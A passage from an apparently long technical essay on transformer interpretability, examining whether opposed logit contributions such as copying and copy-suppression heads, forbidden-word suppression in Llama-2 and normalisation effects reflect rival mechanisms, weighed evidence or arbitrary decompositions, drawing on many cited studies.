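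So the fact often remains recoverable while the model is copying, as the rival-mechanisms view requires. But subtracting only three times the same vector made the models copy from vague sentences that they would not normally copy from. Restoring recall took ten times the strength, worked only when applied at the false word, and made the text less fluent. Farahani and colleagues describe the model's task as "arbitration" between two sources. A single direction that shifts the balance both ways looks to me more like a shared setting than two independent mechanisms, though a shared setting could work by strengthening one mechanism and weakening the other.

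In other cases copying seems to have no rival. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, tested 17 models on small invented languages. A prompt might define endings for "big", "small", "one" and "many", show that "big one zud" is "zud-or-um", and ask for "big many wug". The rule gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the nearest example gives "wug-or-um". About a third of the models preferred the copied form. Disabling the heads that favoured it lowered its probability, but the models still preferred it. In a separate training experiment, they reduced such heads' attention to the copied ending almost to zero in a 360-million-parameter model, which still never generated the correct form. They conclude that the right answer "must be built rather than unblocked".

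Applying a rule is a different task from recalling a fact, so this doesn't refute Ortu and colleagues. But it shows that we can't infer a losing mechanism from the presence of heads that favour the winning answer. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, found the same problem with facts. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters named none of the book authors correctly even without a false statement in the prompt. When these models copy a false author, there is no correctly recalled answer for copying to compete with. World capitals are a better test of competition, since models with 1.4 billion parameters or more recall at least 85% of them.

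### Heads that change sides

If memory and context are separate mechanisms, the heads that belong to one should not also contribute to the other. Li, Chen and Tong (2025) tested this in Gemma-2b in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*. They picked the four heads whose removal most raised the probability of the false answer when the prompt contained a single false sentence. They then presented the false claim in a coherent, persuasive passage. For two of the four heads, removal now lowered the false answer's probability, by 0.17 and 0.13. Li and colleagues call this "superposition", meaning that influential heads contribute to both memory and context, in proportions that depend on the input.

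The subject matter can have the same effect. In Pythia-6.9B, Campregher and colleagues found a head, L24H5, that favours the copied word when the answer is a place and the fact when the answer is a language. Its average margin over all prompts is only 0.03, so it would be missed in a study of averages alone, although its effect on single prompts is often large. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, the most influential heads varied in strength with the subject matter but did not change which answer they favoured.

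The effects of intervening on several heads also don't add up as they would if each head belonged to one of two rival mechanisms. With persuasive passages, Li and colleagues raised the true answer's probability from 0.03 to 0.12 by intervening on the most helpful component, to 0.24 with the top three, but only to 0.14 with the top ten. This is probably because later components depend on earlier ones.

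A defender of the view can reply that two mechanisms can share heads, just as two bus routes can share a road. That seems right, and it means there could still be two processes. But the defender then loses the method that made the claim of two processes testable, which was to sort heads by the word they favour and measure the strength of each side. If mechanisms can share heads, a head's contribution to the margin no longer shows which mechanism it belongs to.

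The winner also depends more on phrasing than one would expect from the figure of 96%. When Campregher and colleagues varied only the phrasing of the two sentences, GPT-2 small gave between 10 and 2,186 factual answers out of 10,000. It gave the fewest when both sentences had the same elaborate structure, which makes it easy to continue the second by repeating the first. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced "Redefine" with "Fact Check", factual answers fell slightly, from 5.0% to 3.4%. GPT-2 small seems to be mostly finishing a repeated sentence rather than following an instruction to redefine anything.

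Newer models are sensitive to wording too. Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 models and found that larger ones tend to favour memorised answers, but that rephrasing the question could change the share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points. They conclude that the balance between memory and context is "not a stable, model-level property". This sensitivity is compatible with rivalry, since small changes can decide a close contest. But it makes "copying beats recall in GPT-2 small" a claim about a particular kind of prompt as much as about the model.

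The effect of the boost is also limited to certain categories of prompt. Over half of the original GPT-2 prompts concern cars or computers, and many of these ask who makes a product whose name starts with the maker's name. Dotsinski and colleagues found that, after the boost, the factual answer came first more often than the copied word in these two categories and in telecommunications, while the copied word still came first more often in every other category.

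### Opposition in larger models

Dotsinski and colleagues also ran the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. One head, L27H20, strongly favoured the copied word, while the contributions that favoured the fact were small and spread over many heads. The team switched off L27H20 and, separately, boosted the two heads that most favoured the fact by a factor of five. Neither change had much effect, with factual answers rising only from 15% to 22%.

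This could mean that Llama 3.1 8B has no specialised heads that settle the outcome, or that the method failed to find them. Dotsinski and colleagues leave both possibilities open. About half of each word's final logit appeared only in the last layer. They could not explain this, and it suggests that their measurements missed something. Size alone can't be the reason, because Pythia-6.9B is nearly as large and three of its heads responded clearly to the boost.

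A comparison within one family of models gives firmer evidence about the effect of size, though on a different task. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right continuation is "Mary". Some heads raise "Mary" by copying it from earlier in the sentence, and suppression heads lower it. The suppression heads subtract about 1.1 logits in Pythia-410M, equal to 25% of the final margin between the two names, and about 0.2 logits, or 5%, in Pythia-12B. Both models choose the right name almost every time, so the larger one succeeds with much less opposition from these heads. But Gupta and colleagues counted two suppression heads in each model, and these figures would not include weak suppression spread over many other heads.

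The best-supported opposing mechanisms are copying and copy suppression. In GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B, researchers have identified the heads on each side, and two later studies from the University of Amsterdam, which share an author, confirmed that changing the suppression heads changes the answers. The two kinds of head push a single word's logit in opposite directions, whether or not the word is true. The evidence that recall is a separate rival to copying is weaker, and comes more from steering whole models than from the signs of particular heads' contributions. The case for a few specialised rivals is weaker still in larger models, since the same method found one strong head for copying in Llama 3.1 8B and no comparable head against it.

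## The view that opposed contributions are evidence being weighed

On a third view, the opposed contributions to a transformer's logits are evidence being weighed. Each component's output is a consideration for or against a word, and the next-token distribution is the estimate that results from pooling them. Similarly, a weather forecaster might see a falling barometer as a reason to expect rain and a clear sky as a reason not to, and combine the two into a single probability. If she forecasts a dry day, it would be odd to say that the sky won a competition with the barometer.

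This view fits the suppression heads in the iPhone experiment better than the view that components are rivals. Those heads suppress one answer without promoting another, and evidence against one answer needn't favour any particular alternative. The view also predicts more than the modest deflationary position that some terms are positive and others are negative. Evidence can be weighed well or badly, so if components weigh evidence, their contributions should be about the right size to make the model's probabilities accurate.

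### How adding logits combines evidence

Softmax exponentiates the logits, and *e* to the power of a sum is the product of *e* to the power of each term. If cᵢ(w) is the contribution of component *i* to the logit of word *w*, with the shared normalisation scale held fixed, then

p(w) = e^c₁(w) × e^c₂(w) × … × e^cₙ(w) / Z

where Z is the total of the same product over all the words in the vocabulary. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, calls a model of this form a product of experts: it multiplies the experts' probabilities together and then rescales the results to sum to one. Hinton imagines a model of sentences in which one expert makes sure that the tenses agree and another that the verb agrees with its subject in number. The factors don't have to be probabilities, only positive numbers, and *e* to any power is positive.

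In the example about the capital of France, the recall part multiplies the score for "Paris" by e⁴, or about 54.6, and the suppression part multiplies it by e⁻³, or about 0.05. The result is 2.7, or a probability of 0.245 after rescaling. If the network instead turned each part's contributions into a separate distribution and averaged the three, "Paris" would get a probability of 0.365. In an average, one part can only dilute the probability that another part gives to a word, but in a product, a single factor close to zero can rule the word out.

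Bayes's rule has the same form. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and an observation changes them as follows:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the observation if the event happens / chance of it if not)

The ratio in brackets is the Bayes factor. Suppose it rains on one day in four, so the odds of rain are 1 to 3. A falling barometer is six times as likely before rain as before a dry day, and a clear sky is a quarter as likely. If the two signs are independent, the odds become 1/3 × 6 × 1/4 = 1/2, or a one-in-three chance of rain. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition: −1.099 + 1.792 − 1.386 = −0.693.

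Wang and colleagues prove the link to logits in their study of forbidden facts. The odds of a word are e^x / s, where *x* is its logit and *s* is the sum of the exponentials of all the other logits. Adding *c* to *x* multiplies the odds by e^c, which is exactly the effect of a log Bayes factor of *c*. The suppression part in the example therefore cuts the odds of "Paris" about twentyfold, from 6.5 to 0.32. A component that changes several logits at once has a single factor for each pair of words, though not for each word, because the log of the ratio between two words' probabilities is the difference between their logits.

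This algebra alone gives us no reason to believe the view, because any network that applies softmax to a sum is a product of experts in this sense, even if its weights are random. A Bayes factor compares how likely an observation is under two hypotheses, but the algebra only guarantees that e^c is a positive number. Whether the numbers in a trained network track such comparisons is an empirical question.

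### A thousandfold cut in the odds

Wang and colleagues applied the Bayesian reading to Llama-2 chat models in 2023. They told the model to answer truthfully in one word and not to say a particular word, then gave it the start of a fact, such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of". They forbade the right answer, "California", in one version of the prompt and a wrong answer, such as "Florida", in another.

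Forbidding the right answer cut its odds by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. But the researchers had kept only facts that the model got right when the prompt forbade a different word, and only prompts on which forbidding the right answer cut its odds at least a hundredfold. The average therefore shows how strong the effect is in cases where it is large, but gives little information about how often those cases occur.

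To find the components responsible, they took one component's term at a time from the prompt that forbade the right answer, swapped it into the sum for the harmless prompt, and measured the change in the log-odds of the right answer. "If we imagine that Llama-2 is a Bayesian model", they write, this change is the component's average log Bayes factor. The strongest component in the 7-billion-parameter model, head L18H9, cut the odds by a factor of only 2.3. Replacing the top 35 components (28 heads and 7 MLP blocks) out of 1,057 together reproduced the full thousandfold cut. The 13-billion and 70-billion versions needed 36 and 34 components.

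This looks more like an accumulation of moderate considerations than a contest between two mechanisms. The model's replacement answer also fits this view, since it was usually the word that ranked highest without the prohibition, excluding the right answer and its close variants. If the ranking was "Football", "Futbol", "FOOT", "Tennis", the model would answer "Tennis". The suppressing components reduced the weight on one candidate and its variants, and whatever had produced the original ranking supplied the next candidate.

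The experiment doesn't show that Llama-2 is Bayesian, though. Wang and colleagues chose log-odds largely for a practical reason, because a rise from 99% to 99.9999% barely changes the probability but adds 9.2 nats to the logit. The suppressing heads' output is also unreliable as evidence, since some of them fire on words the prompt has not forbidden.

The arithmetic can explain why a prohibition of fixed strength would fail on the most expected words, which is roughly the pattern that Rana found in Qwen. If a prohibition divides a word's odds by 1,000, a word that would have had a probability of 99% falls to 9%, but one that would have had 99.99% falls only to 91%. Any account on which the contributions add up predicts the same pattern, so it doesn't favour the evidence view in particular. The strength also isn't really fixed, since the suppressing heads in Llama-2 attend more to the forbidden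 word when it is also the right answer. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that a few middle-layer heads attend more to a concept when the prompt tells the model to suppress it than when the prompt merely mentions it, although average attention to the concept is slightly lower.

### Copy suppression and calibration

If contributions are evidence, there should be some benefit to prediction in having heads that lower words which other components favour. The best-studied example is L10H7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two heads that Ortu and colleagues boosted to get "Apple" instead of "Google". McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied it on ordinary web text, where nobody had arranged for two answers to clash. They describe what it does in three steps, using the prompt "All's fair in love and":

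1. Components in earlier layers predict that the next word is "love", which has already appeared in the text.
2. L10H7 picks up this prediction from the residual stream and attends back to the earlier "love".
3. L10H7 writes a vector that lowers the logit for "love", which makes "war" more probable.

The last two steps are visible in the head's weights. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, when the stream predicts a token, the head attends to that token more than to any other. For 84.70% of tokens, attending to the token puts it among the ten whose logits the head lowers most. McDougall and colleagues then removed everything L10H7 does except copy suppression. This moved the next-token distribution 23.1% as far as ablating the head's direct effect completely did, so they attribute the remaining 76.9% of the head's impact to copy suppression.

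L10H7 lowers the model's average prediction error and improves its calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she gives a 30% chance of rain. Most heads in GPT-2 small concentrate probability on fewer words and make the model more overconfident. L10H7 stands out from the other heads in how much it spreads probability out and reduces overconfidence.

This is the best support for the evidence view, because a head that merely opposed copying as strongly as possible could easily make the model's probabilities worse. But it isn't proof. McDougall and colleagues point out that better calibration may be a side effect of a head that formed for some other reason, and they don't explain what determines how strongly the head suppresses a word in a given text. L10H7 also makes the prediction worse on almost as many completions as it improves. That alone isn't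 strong evidence against the view, since useful evidence can often mislead and still help on average.

L10H7's output is harder to interpret as evidence. A word that has already appeared in a text is usually more likely to appear again, so the earlier "love" is hardly evidence against another "love". The head seems instead to correct an overestimate. If the forecaster has two barometers on the same wall, the second adds no information. If she counts both, she multiplies the odds of rain by 36 when she should multiply them by 6. She could fix the mistake by dividing by 6, which would look like evidence of dry weather but would only remove the double counting. Several copying heads that all read the same earlier word could cause similar double counting, and a suppression head could undo it. A negative contribution might therefore be evidence against a word or a correction for overcounted evidence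 in its favour, and we can't tell which from its sign.

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) studies how such heads develop during training. It uses the same kind of sentence as Gupta and colleagues, which names John twice and should continue with "Mary", the person he gives a drink to. Here the suppression head does seem to respond to evidence against a word, because people rarely give drinks to themselves.

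Early in training, Pythia models get these sentences wrong more often than chance. After 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter model scored the right name higher on only 31.7% of prompts, even though it was steadily getting better at predicting ordinary text. Dahiya and Blondin identified a set of heads that were copying the repeated name. Replacing those heads' outputs with their averages from prompts without a repeated name moved the logit margin 0.80 nats towards the right name. The head that later suppresses the repeated name was almost inactive at this point, with 0.9% of its attention on the name's second mention. That share rose to 85% a thousand steps later and 93% by the end of training.

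They also copied the suppression head's final weights into the early model and changed nothing else. This closed 35% of the gap between the early and final margins in the 160-million-parameter model, 68% in a 410-million-parameter model and 41% in a 1-billion-parameter model. So one trained head can produce a good part of its effect before the other components have adapted to it.

Copying develops before suppression, as one would expect if suppression is a correction, since there is nothing to correct until the model has learned to copy. This is weak evidence, because rival mechanisms could also develop one after the other. Dahiya and Blondin mention that suppression may become useful only once copying exists, but their experiments don't explain why copying comes first, and they say the order could instead come from the training data.

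### Whether the evidence is independent

Log Bayes factors can be added together only if the pieces of evidence are independent both when we assume it will rain and when we assume it will stay dry. Under each assumption, learning about one sign must not change how likely the other is. The two barometers don't meet this condition.

Wang and colleagues tested their own Bayesian reading by comparing the sum of the effects of replacing components one at a time with the effect of replacing the same components together. The two were close when they replaced only a few components, especially in the larger models. With more components, the sum fell short of the combined effect.

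But this only checks whether the effects add up. Two heads that copied the same word from the same place could pass it perfectly, even though the sum would count one fact twice. The patching was also first-order, so it excluded any influence of one component on another. The shortfall must therefore come from the steps after the sum, where the components share a scale and softmax divides probability among the words.

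Components do influence one another strongly when researchers allow it. L11H10, the other head that Ortu and colleagues boosted, also suppresses copying, one layer after L10H7. Once L10H7 has lowered a word, L11H10 has less to suppress, and when researchers ablate L10H7, L11H10 often takes over the suppression. McDougall and colleagues also ablated three heads that copy the right name in sentences about two people. Later heads compensated for part of the loss, and 39% of this compensation came from L10H7 and L11H10, which now had less copying to suppress. The contributions of these two heads depend so heavily on what other components have written that it makes little sense to treat them as independent evidence about the text.

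A defender of the view has a good reply, because Bayes's rule also covers dependent evidence. Each new factor just has to take account of the evidence already counted:

log-odds after A and B = log-odds before + log Bayes factor of A + log Bayes factor of B given A

For the second barometer, the last term is zero. A component that reads the residual stream before writing to it could compute a term of this kind, so the model may even be able to weigh overlapping evidence correctly because its components read one another's output. But on this reply, a component's contribution has evidential weight only relative to what earlier components have written. Measuring each component separately while holding the others fixed, as Wang and colleagues did, would not in general recover those weights.

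To check whether a transformer computes the right terms, we need a task with known correct probabilities. In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained 45 models, each with 4,051 parameters, on an artificial language. Each item contains, in random order, a "parent" token that takes one of two values and two "child" tokens that each match the parent with a fixed probability. If that probability is 0.8, seeing one child gives odds of 4 to 1 that the parent matches it. Two children that agree give odds of 16 to 1, and two that disagree cancel out, leaving even odds.

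The language had three sets of tokens, each with its own matching probability. For one set, Mohammadpour and Franke withheld the cases in which a model has to predict the parent from both children. The models still did much better on these cases than a random baseline, although two agreeing children shifted their predictions less than they should have. The researchers also added a vector to the residual stream along the direction that carries the evidence. This changed the predictions for both the parent and the child not yet seen, and the two changes closely followed the relation that Bayes's rule requires. They call this genuine Bayesian inference for the task, but caution that the result doesn't transfer directly to large models.

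The way these models combine evidence fits the view poorly. Attention roughly averages the two children's vectors, so two agreeing children push the stream no further in their direction than one child does. Most of the extra strength comes from the final normalisation, which divides by a smaller number for two children because their combined vector is shorter overall than the vector for one. The amount of evidence therefore mostly affects the scale that all components share, rather than any component's own term in the sum.

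When the children conflict, they cancel inside the attention average, before anything reaches the residual stream, so no component has to oppose another. A transformer can therefore weigh conflicting evidence without opposed contributions, and finding such contributions in a larger model doesn't show that we have found where it weighs evidence.

*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes a small model that comes closer to fitting the view. The model was trained on text from a process with three hidden states, and its attention adds vectors that point towards the corners of a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The intermediate totals still differ markedly from the correct beliefs, and only the final ones match.

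### Whether an instruction is evidence

The case of the forbidden word raises a more basic objection. Unlike a falling barometer, which is a sign of rain, the instruction "do not say Paris" is a demand. It doesn't describe anything, and it would still be a demand if everyone ignored it. Nobody has done anything wrong when a forecaster finds that one sign outweighs another, but a model that says "Paris" has failed to do what the user asked.

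The natural reply is that a demand can also be evidence about what will happen. A passer-by who sees a "No parking" sign can infer that fewer cars will probably be parked on that side of the street, even if she doesn't drive. Similarly, when a user forbids a word in a dialogue, the answer usually avoids it, so anyone predicting the text should lower the odds of that word. A network trained on such dialogues could learn to do the same.

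Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose a general theory of this kind, in which everything in the prompt, instructions included, is evidence about which of the concepts learned in training applies. The log-odds of a concept are its prior log-odds plus the log Bayes factor of the prompt. The theory predicted the average behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B well, provided that each further example counted for less than the one before. They tested it on series of worked examples, not on prohibitions. The theory concerns the model's behaviour as a whole, so it could be correct even if no individual component's output were a piece of evidence.

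The reply works best for base models, which are trained only to predict existing text. Such a model can be right or wrong about which word the author actually wrote. Chat models are trained further to give answers that people want. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds that this further training makes instruction-tuned models significantly worse calibrated than base models. That finding is about confidence in whole answers, so it doesn't settle how well calibrated each next-token distribution is, but it does make a chat model's probabilities harder to read as estimates of what comes next. The evidence that L10H7 improves calibration comes from GPT-2 small, which is a base model, while the experiments on forbidden words used chat models.

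The comparison with forecasting is also weaker when a model generates its own answer. A weather forecast doesn't affect whether it rains, but when a model samples its answer, the probability it gives to "Paris" is the chance that it says "Paris", so there is no separate fact about the next word for the estimate to match. A defender could say that the model is estimating what a good assistant would write, but following the user's instructions is part of being a good assistant, so we would have to treat the prohibition as a demand to judge whether the estimate was accurate.

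## Whether the summed parts are real or only one way to split a total

All three views assume that a component's contribution is something in the network, and that the −3 the suppression part adds to "Paris" is therefore as real as the total. A sceptic can object that anyone can split any total into opposed parts. The logits (1, 2, 0) from the example about the capital of France are also the sum of (101, 2, 0) and (−100, 0, 0), but nobody would infer from this that the network is strongly promoting and strongly suppressing "Paris" at the same time. If the −3 is no more real than the −100, the three views differ only over how to describe an arbitrary split of the total.

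### Splits that the architecture fixes

One reply is that a transformer does some of the splitting itself, because its components compute their outputs separately before the network adds them. Nothing in the network computes the −100, but the −3 is the output of a particular component, and a researcher can record, replace or delete it.

But an engineer could build opposing components into a network without changing its output. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out that one head always equals the sum of two heads with the same attention pattern, one scaled by α and the other by 1 − α. If α is 101, a head that raises the logit for "Paris" by 1 becomes one head that raises it by 101 and another that lowers it by 100. The enlarged network gives the same output as the original on every prompt, yet deleting either new head would severely damage its answers. So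 opposition between components depends on how a network computes its function, not on which function it computes, just as two companies with the same profit can have very different revenues and costs.

Trained networks have much less of this freedom than the trick suggests. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) starts from a theorem that, under mild conditions, two attention layers with identical outputs on every input must have the same number of heads, and each head in one must match a head in the other, apart from their order and changes of basis inside a head. One condition is that no two heads in a layer compute their attention scores with the same combined matrix, which excludes the trick with α. Almost all possible weights satisfy the conditions. The paper also extends the analysis to the rotary position encoding that Llama and Qwen models use. The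 theorem covers only a single attention layer, so two whole networks might still give the same outputs on every prompt while having quite different heads.

The changes of basis don't alter the parts being summed here. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) gives the example of multiplying a head's value weights by a positive number and dividing its output weights by the same number. The head still adds the same vector to the stream, but the gradients, which many attribution methods rely on, change. Some other scores are less robust than a head's output. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) found that one attribution rule gives different scores to two ways of factoring the same function.

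### Removing a part

Deleting parts answers the sceptic more directly. Removing the suppression part from the example raises the probability of "Paris" to 0.867, but the two-part model with the same original probabilities has no suppression part to remove.

This test requires removing something the network computed. A sceptic might object that it is too easy to pass, since a researcher can also make "Paris" almost certain by subtracting (−100, 0, 0) from either model's logits, but that only adds a new vector to the calculation. The researcher's vector is the same for every prompt, whereas the suppression part's output can change when the prompt no longer forbids "Paris".

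More seriously, the test can miss opposition that is there. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, replaced the outputs of single heads with outputs from unrelated text and found that later components often made up part of the loss. If a head adds 0.5 to the right word's logit but replacing its output lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has restored 0.3. In their experiments, this repair was incomplete on average and very uneven. On some tokens it exceeded the head's own contribution, so the model did better with the head's output replaced. Removing a suppression head may therefore change little because another head substitutes for it, as L11H10 often does for L10H7 in GPT-2 small.

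### Raising one word or lowering all the others

Even a part that passes the removal test can be described in logits in more than one way. Adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so raising one word's logit has the same effect as lowering all the others by the same amount. The recall part's (+4, 0, 0) is therefore interchangeable with (0, −4, −4), and the suppression part's (−3, 0, 0) with (0, +3, +3). If we rewrite both this way, neither part changes the logit for "Paris", and they oppose each other on the other two words instead.

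Only the margins stay the same however we write the two parts. Recall adds 4 to the margin of "Paris" over every other word, and suppression subtracts 3. Neither changes the margin between "Lutetia" and "unknown". So a claim that two parts oppose each other on the logit for "Paris" should mean that they oppose each other on every margin that involves "Paris".

In the iPhone experiment, pushing "Google" down has the same effect on the probabilities as pushing every other word up by the same amount. But both differ from recalling "Apple", and the difference shows up in the margin between "Apple" and "Microsoft". A head that only lowers "Google" doesn't change that margin, while a head that recalls the fact should raise it.

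Rushing and Nanda deal with the ambiguity by centring the logits, or subtracting their average over the whole vocabulary. In the example, centring turns (−3, 0, 0) into (−2, +1, +1). With 50,000 words, it would give −2.99994 for "Paris" and +0.00006 for each of the others, so "lowers Paris" would be almost exactly right. Centring is still a convention, and the average gives absurd continuations the same weight as plausible ones.

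*DeltaTrace* (2026) derives an exact rule for how softmax converts changes in logits into changes in probability, and applies it to attention weights. The rule subtracts a weighted average of all the logit changes from each logit change, then multiplies the result by a number between the old and new probabilities. A constant added to every logit cancels in the subtraction, and the changes in probability sum to zero. In the example, adding the suppression part to the other two lowers the probability of "Paris" by 0.622. The probability of "Lutetia" rises by 0.548 and that of "unknown" by 0.074, although the part adds nothing to either of their logits.

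Components still often oppose each other on the logit difference between some pair of words, so a claim of opposition is only interesting if the researcher chooses the pair before looking at the contributions.

### Cancellation depends on the size of the parts

The simplest measure of how far contributions cancel is the ratio of the net contribution to the gross:

net / gross = |c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ| / (|c₁| + |c₂| + … + |cₙ|)

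The ratio is 1 if every part pushes the same way and 0 if the parts cancel completely. For the margin between "Paris" and "unknown", the two-part model has a ratio of 1, and the model with a suppression part has a ratio of 1/7.

The ratio also depends on what we count as one part. Suppose that recall and suppression are two heads in the same layer, and that the recall head's +4 is made up of +6 from the word "France" and −2 from another word in the prompt. The same calculation then gives three different answers:

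| Unit | Contributions to the margin | Net | Gross | Net / gross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | +1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Head | +4, −3 | 1 | 7 | 0.14 |
| Head and source word | +6, −2, −3 | 1 | 11 | 0.09 |

Splitting a component's contribution into smaller parts never changes the net (the sum of the contributions) and never reduces the gross (the sum of their absolute values). Measured cancellation is therefore at least as large with finer units as with coarser ones, and usually larger, so no single figure describes how much opposition a model contains.

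*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the difference can be in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. It examines a neuron that was active on images of a 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for "3". The 16,384 paths from this neuron to the output carried large positive and negative amounts that nearly cancelled. Grouping the paths by the later neurons they passed through hid much of this cancellation, because most of the group totals for a given digit had the same sign.

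Language models show the same pattern. In Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda looked at the tokens on which the last MLP block compensated most for the loss of a particular head. The block as a whole almost always raised the right word's logit, but the neuron that compensated most usually lowered it before the head's output was replaced. The choice of unit also matters for forbidden words. Rana split Qwen's logits by attention and feed-forward block, which leaves out any opposition between heads in the same layer.

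Some splits still describe steps in the network's calculation, because it adds up neurons within a block, heads within a layer and layers within the stream. Two heads can oppose each other while their layer as a whole raises the word's logit. The problem is with statements that leave out the unit, such as "this model has more internal conflict than that one."

A method can also rule out opposition by construction. *TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a hallucination detector that divides a layer's effect on a word's probability among its heads, in proportion to the exponential of each head's logit contribution. Those weights are always positive, so every head's share has the same sign as the layer's effect. If a layer raised the probability of "Paris" and its only heads were the ones with +4 and −3, the suppression head would get credit for 0.09% of the rise. The detector may still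 work well, but we can't use its scores to determine whether heads in a layer oppose each other.

### The final normalisation

The example has so far set aside the final normalisation, whose divisor changes when we remove a part. Suppose the stream contains only the three parts' vectors, with the "Paris" and "Lutetia" directions at right angles. The total (1, 2) has length √5, and without the suppression part it becomes (4, 2), with length √20, which is twice as long. The divisor therefore doubles, so the logits become (2, 1, 0) instead of (4, 2, 0), and "Paris" gets a probability of 0.665 instead of 0.867. Removing the suppression part still helps "Paris", but by much less than we would predict from the table of contributions. The logit for "Lutetia" also falls from 2 to 1, although the suppression part contributed nothing to it.

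A real stream has many more dimensions and hundreds of other outputs, so removing one head changes its length far less. But even a small change matters when it multiplies a large logit. Suppose a word has a logit of 15, of which one head supplies 1, and removing the head scales up everything else by 2%. The logit falls to 14 × 1.02 = 14.28, a drop of 0.72 rather than the 1 that direct logit attribution predicts. If the head had supplied only 0.2, removing it would raise the logit by about 0.1, so the prediction would have the wrong sign. Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing the output of a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where only the normalisation could respond, sometimes raised a logit to which the head had been contributing positively. Across several models, they estimate that changes in the divisor offset roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat this figure as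 a rough guide.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error in direct logit attribution for every head in GPT-2 small. They compared each head's attribution with the change in the correct word's logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream and recalculated the normalisation. On average, the two differed by 49% of the typical size of that change (95% confidence interval: 30% to 66%).

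They then replaced the changing divisors in GPT-2 models with constants, one at a time, and fine-tuned between replacements so that the models could adapt. The resulting models predicted text only slightly worse than the originals. In the small model, the error of direct logit attribution was 0%, as it must be when every step after the sum is linear. A copy fine-tuned with its normalisation left in place had an error of 58%, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the improvement.

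The 49% figure is for single logits, and the error on margins may well be smaller. If a head supplies 1 of a margin of 2 and removing it scales up the rest by 2%, the margin falls by 0.98, close to the predicted 1. The figure also doesn't measure how often the method gets the sign wrong. It is a good reason to distrust exact sizes and small contributions, but a much weaker reason to doubt a large opposed contribution that removal has confirmed.

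The normalisation also lets parts have an effect that hardly appears in the sum. Baroni and colleagues examined three "confidence neurons" in GPT-2 medium, which change all the logits by about the same amount. An equal change to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities the same, so these neurons should barely affect them. Yet holding the neurons at their average activity made the original model's predictions worse and had no effect in the version without normalisation. Their effect must therefore come through the divisor. A larger divisor shrinks every margin, which lowers the leading word's probability without any part opposing that word in particular.

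### Splitting the probability instead

Splitting up the probability itself is one way to try to avoid these problems. *IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) does this by taking a logit-lens reading after each chosen layer and crediting the layer with the change since the last reading. The credits add up exactly to the total change in probability, with the normalisation included. For example, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answers a question about Vietnam with "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi." For the token "capital", the credits are +0.959 for the stages up to layer 12, +0.033 for layer 13, −0.081 for layer 14 and +0.080 for layer 15.

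The apparent opposition from layer 14's negative credit disappears if we leave that layer off the list of chosen layers, because layer 15 then takes over its share and gets a credit of −0.001. Nguyen acknowledges that the credits depend on the chosen layers and ignore any effect a layer has through later ones.

Probability credits also depend on the order in which the parts are added. If recall comes first in the example, then suppression, then the third part, suppression's credit for "Paris" is −0.389. In the reverse order it is only −0.101, because the third part has already made "Paris" unlikely. Suppression contributes −3 to the logit in both cases. Layers have a fixed order, but heads within a layer don't. The third part also gets a negative credit for "Paris" in either order, although it only raises the logit of "Lutetia". Splitting the probability therefore makes opposition look more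 common, since every part that helps a rival word counts as opposing "Paris".

Logit-level methods can err in the other direction. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) ranked heads and neurons by their effect on a target word's logit, including effects through later components. They then switched all of them off and restored them in order of rank. On sentences that name two people, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's probability for the right name rose above 140% of its normal value, then fell as they restored parts that opposed that name. They attribute the fall partly to approximation errors and partly to using logits rather than probabilities, which makes the method miss gains in probability from lowering rival words' logits.

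In the same paper, Jantsch and colleagues compared their scores for all 1,024 heads in the model with the results of activation patching. The two methods agreed on the sign of every head that had an appreciable effect. About 900 of the heads had almost no effect, and the methods agreed much less on their ranking.

### When a later part only deletes an earlier one

Two parts can also write opposite vectors for reasons that have nothing to do with the next word. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a clear case in a four-layer model. Head L0H2, in the first layer, writes a vector that stays in the stream through the second layer. In the third layer, six of the eight heads read that vector and write against it, which typically removes about 91% of it. When the researchers hid L0H2's output from the part of each head that reads content,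 most of the removal stopped. They call this removal erasure. A likely purpose is to free up space in the stream after other parts have used the information.

Direct logit attribution makes erasure look like competition between heads over which word to predict. Given the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model correctly predicts "bottom". The attention head L0H2 appears to favour "bottom" over "top", and the erasing heads tend to cancel contributions like this one. But when Janiak and colleagues gave L0H2 inputs from 300 unrelated texts instead, its apparent support for "bottom" barely changed. The head's output happens to point partly in the direction of "bottom" largely regardless of the prompt, and later heads normally remove most of that output before it can affect the answer. Four other heads that appeared to matter for these predictions also lost much of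 their apparent effect in the same test.

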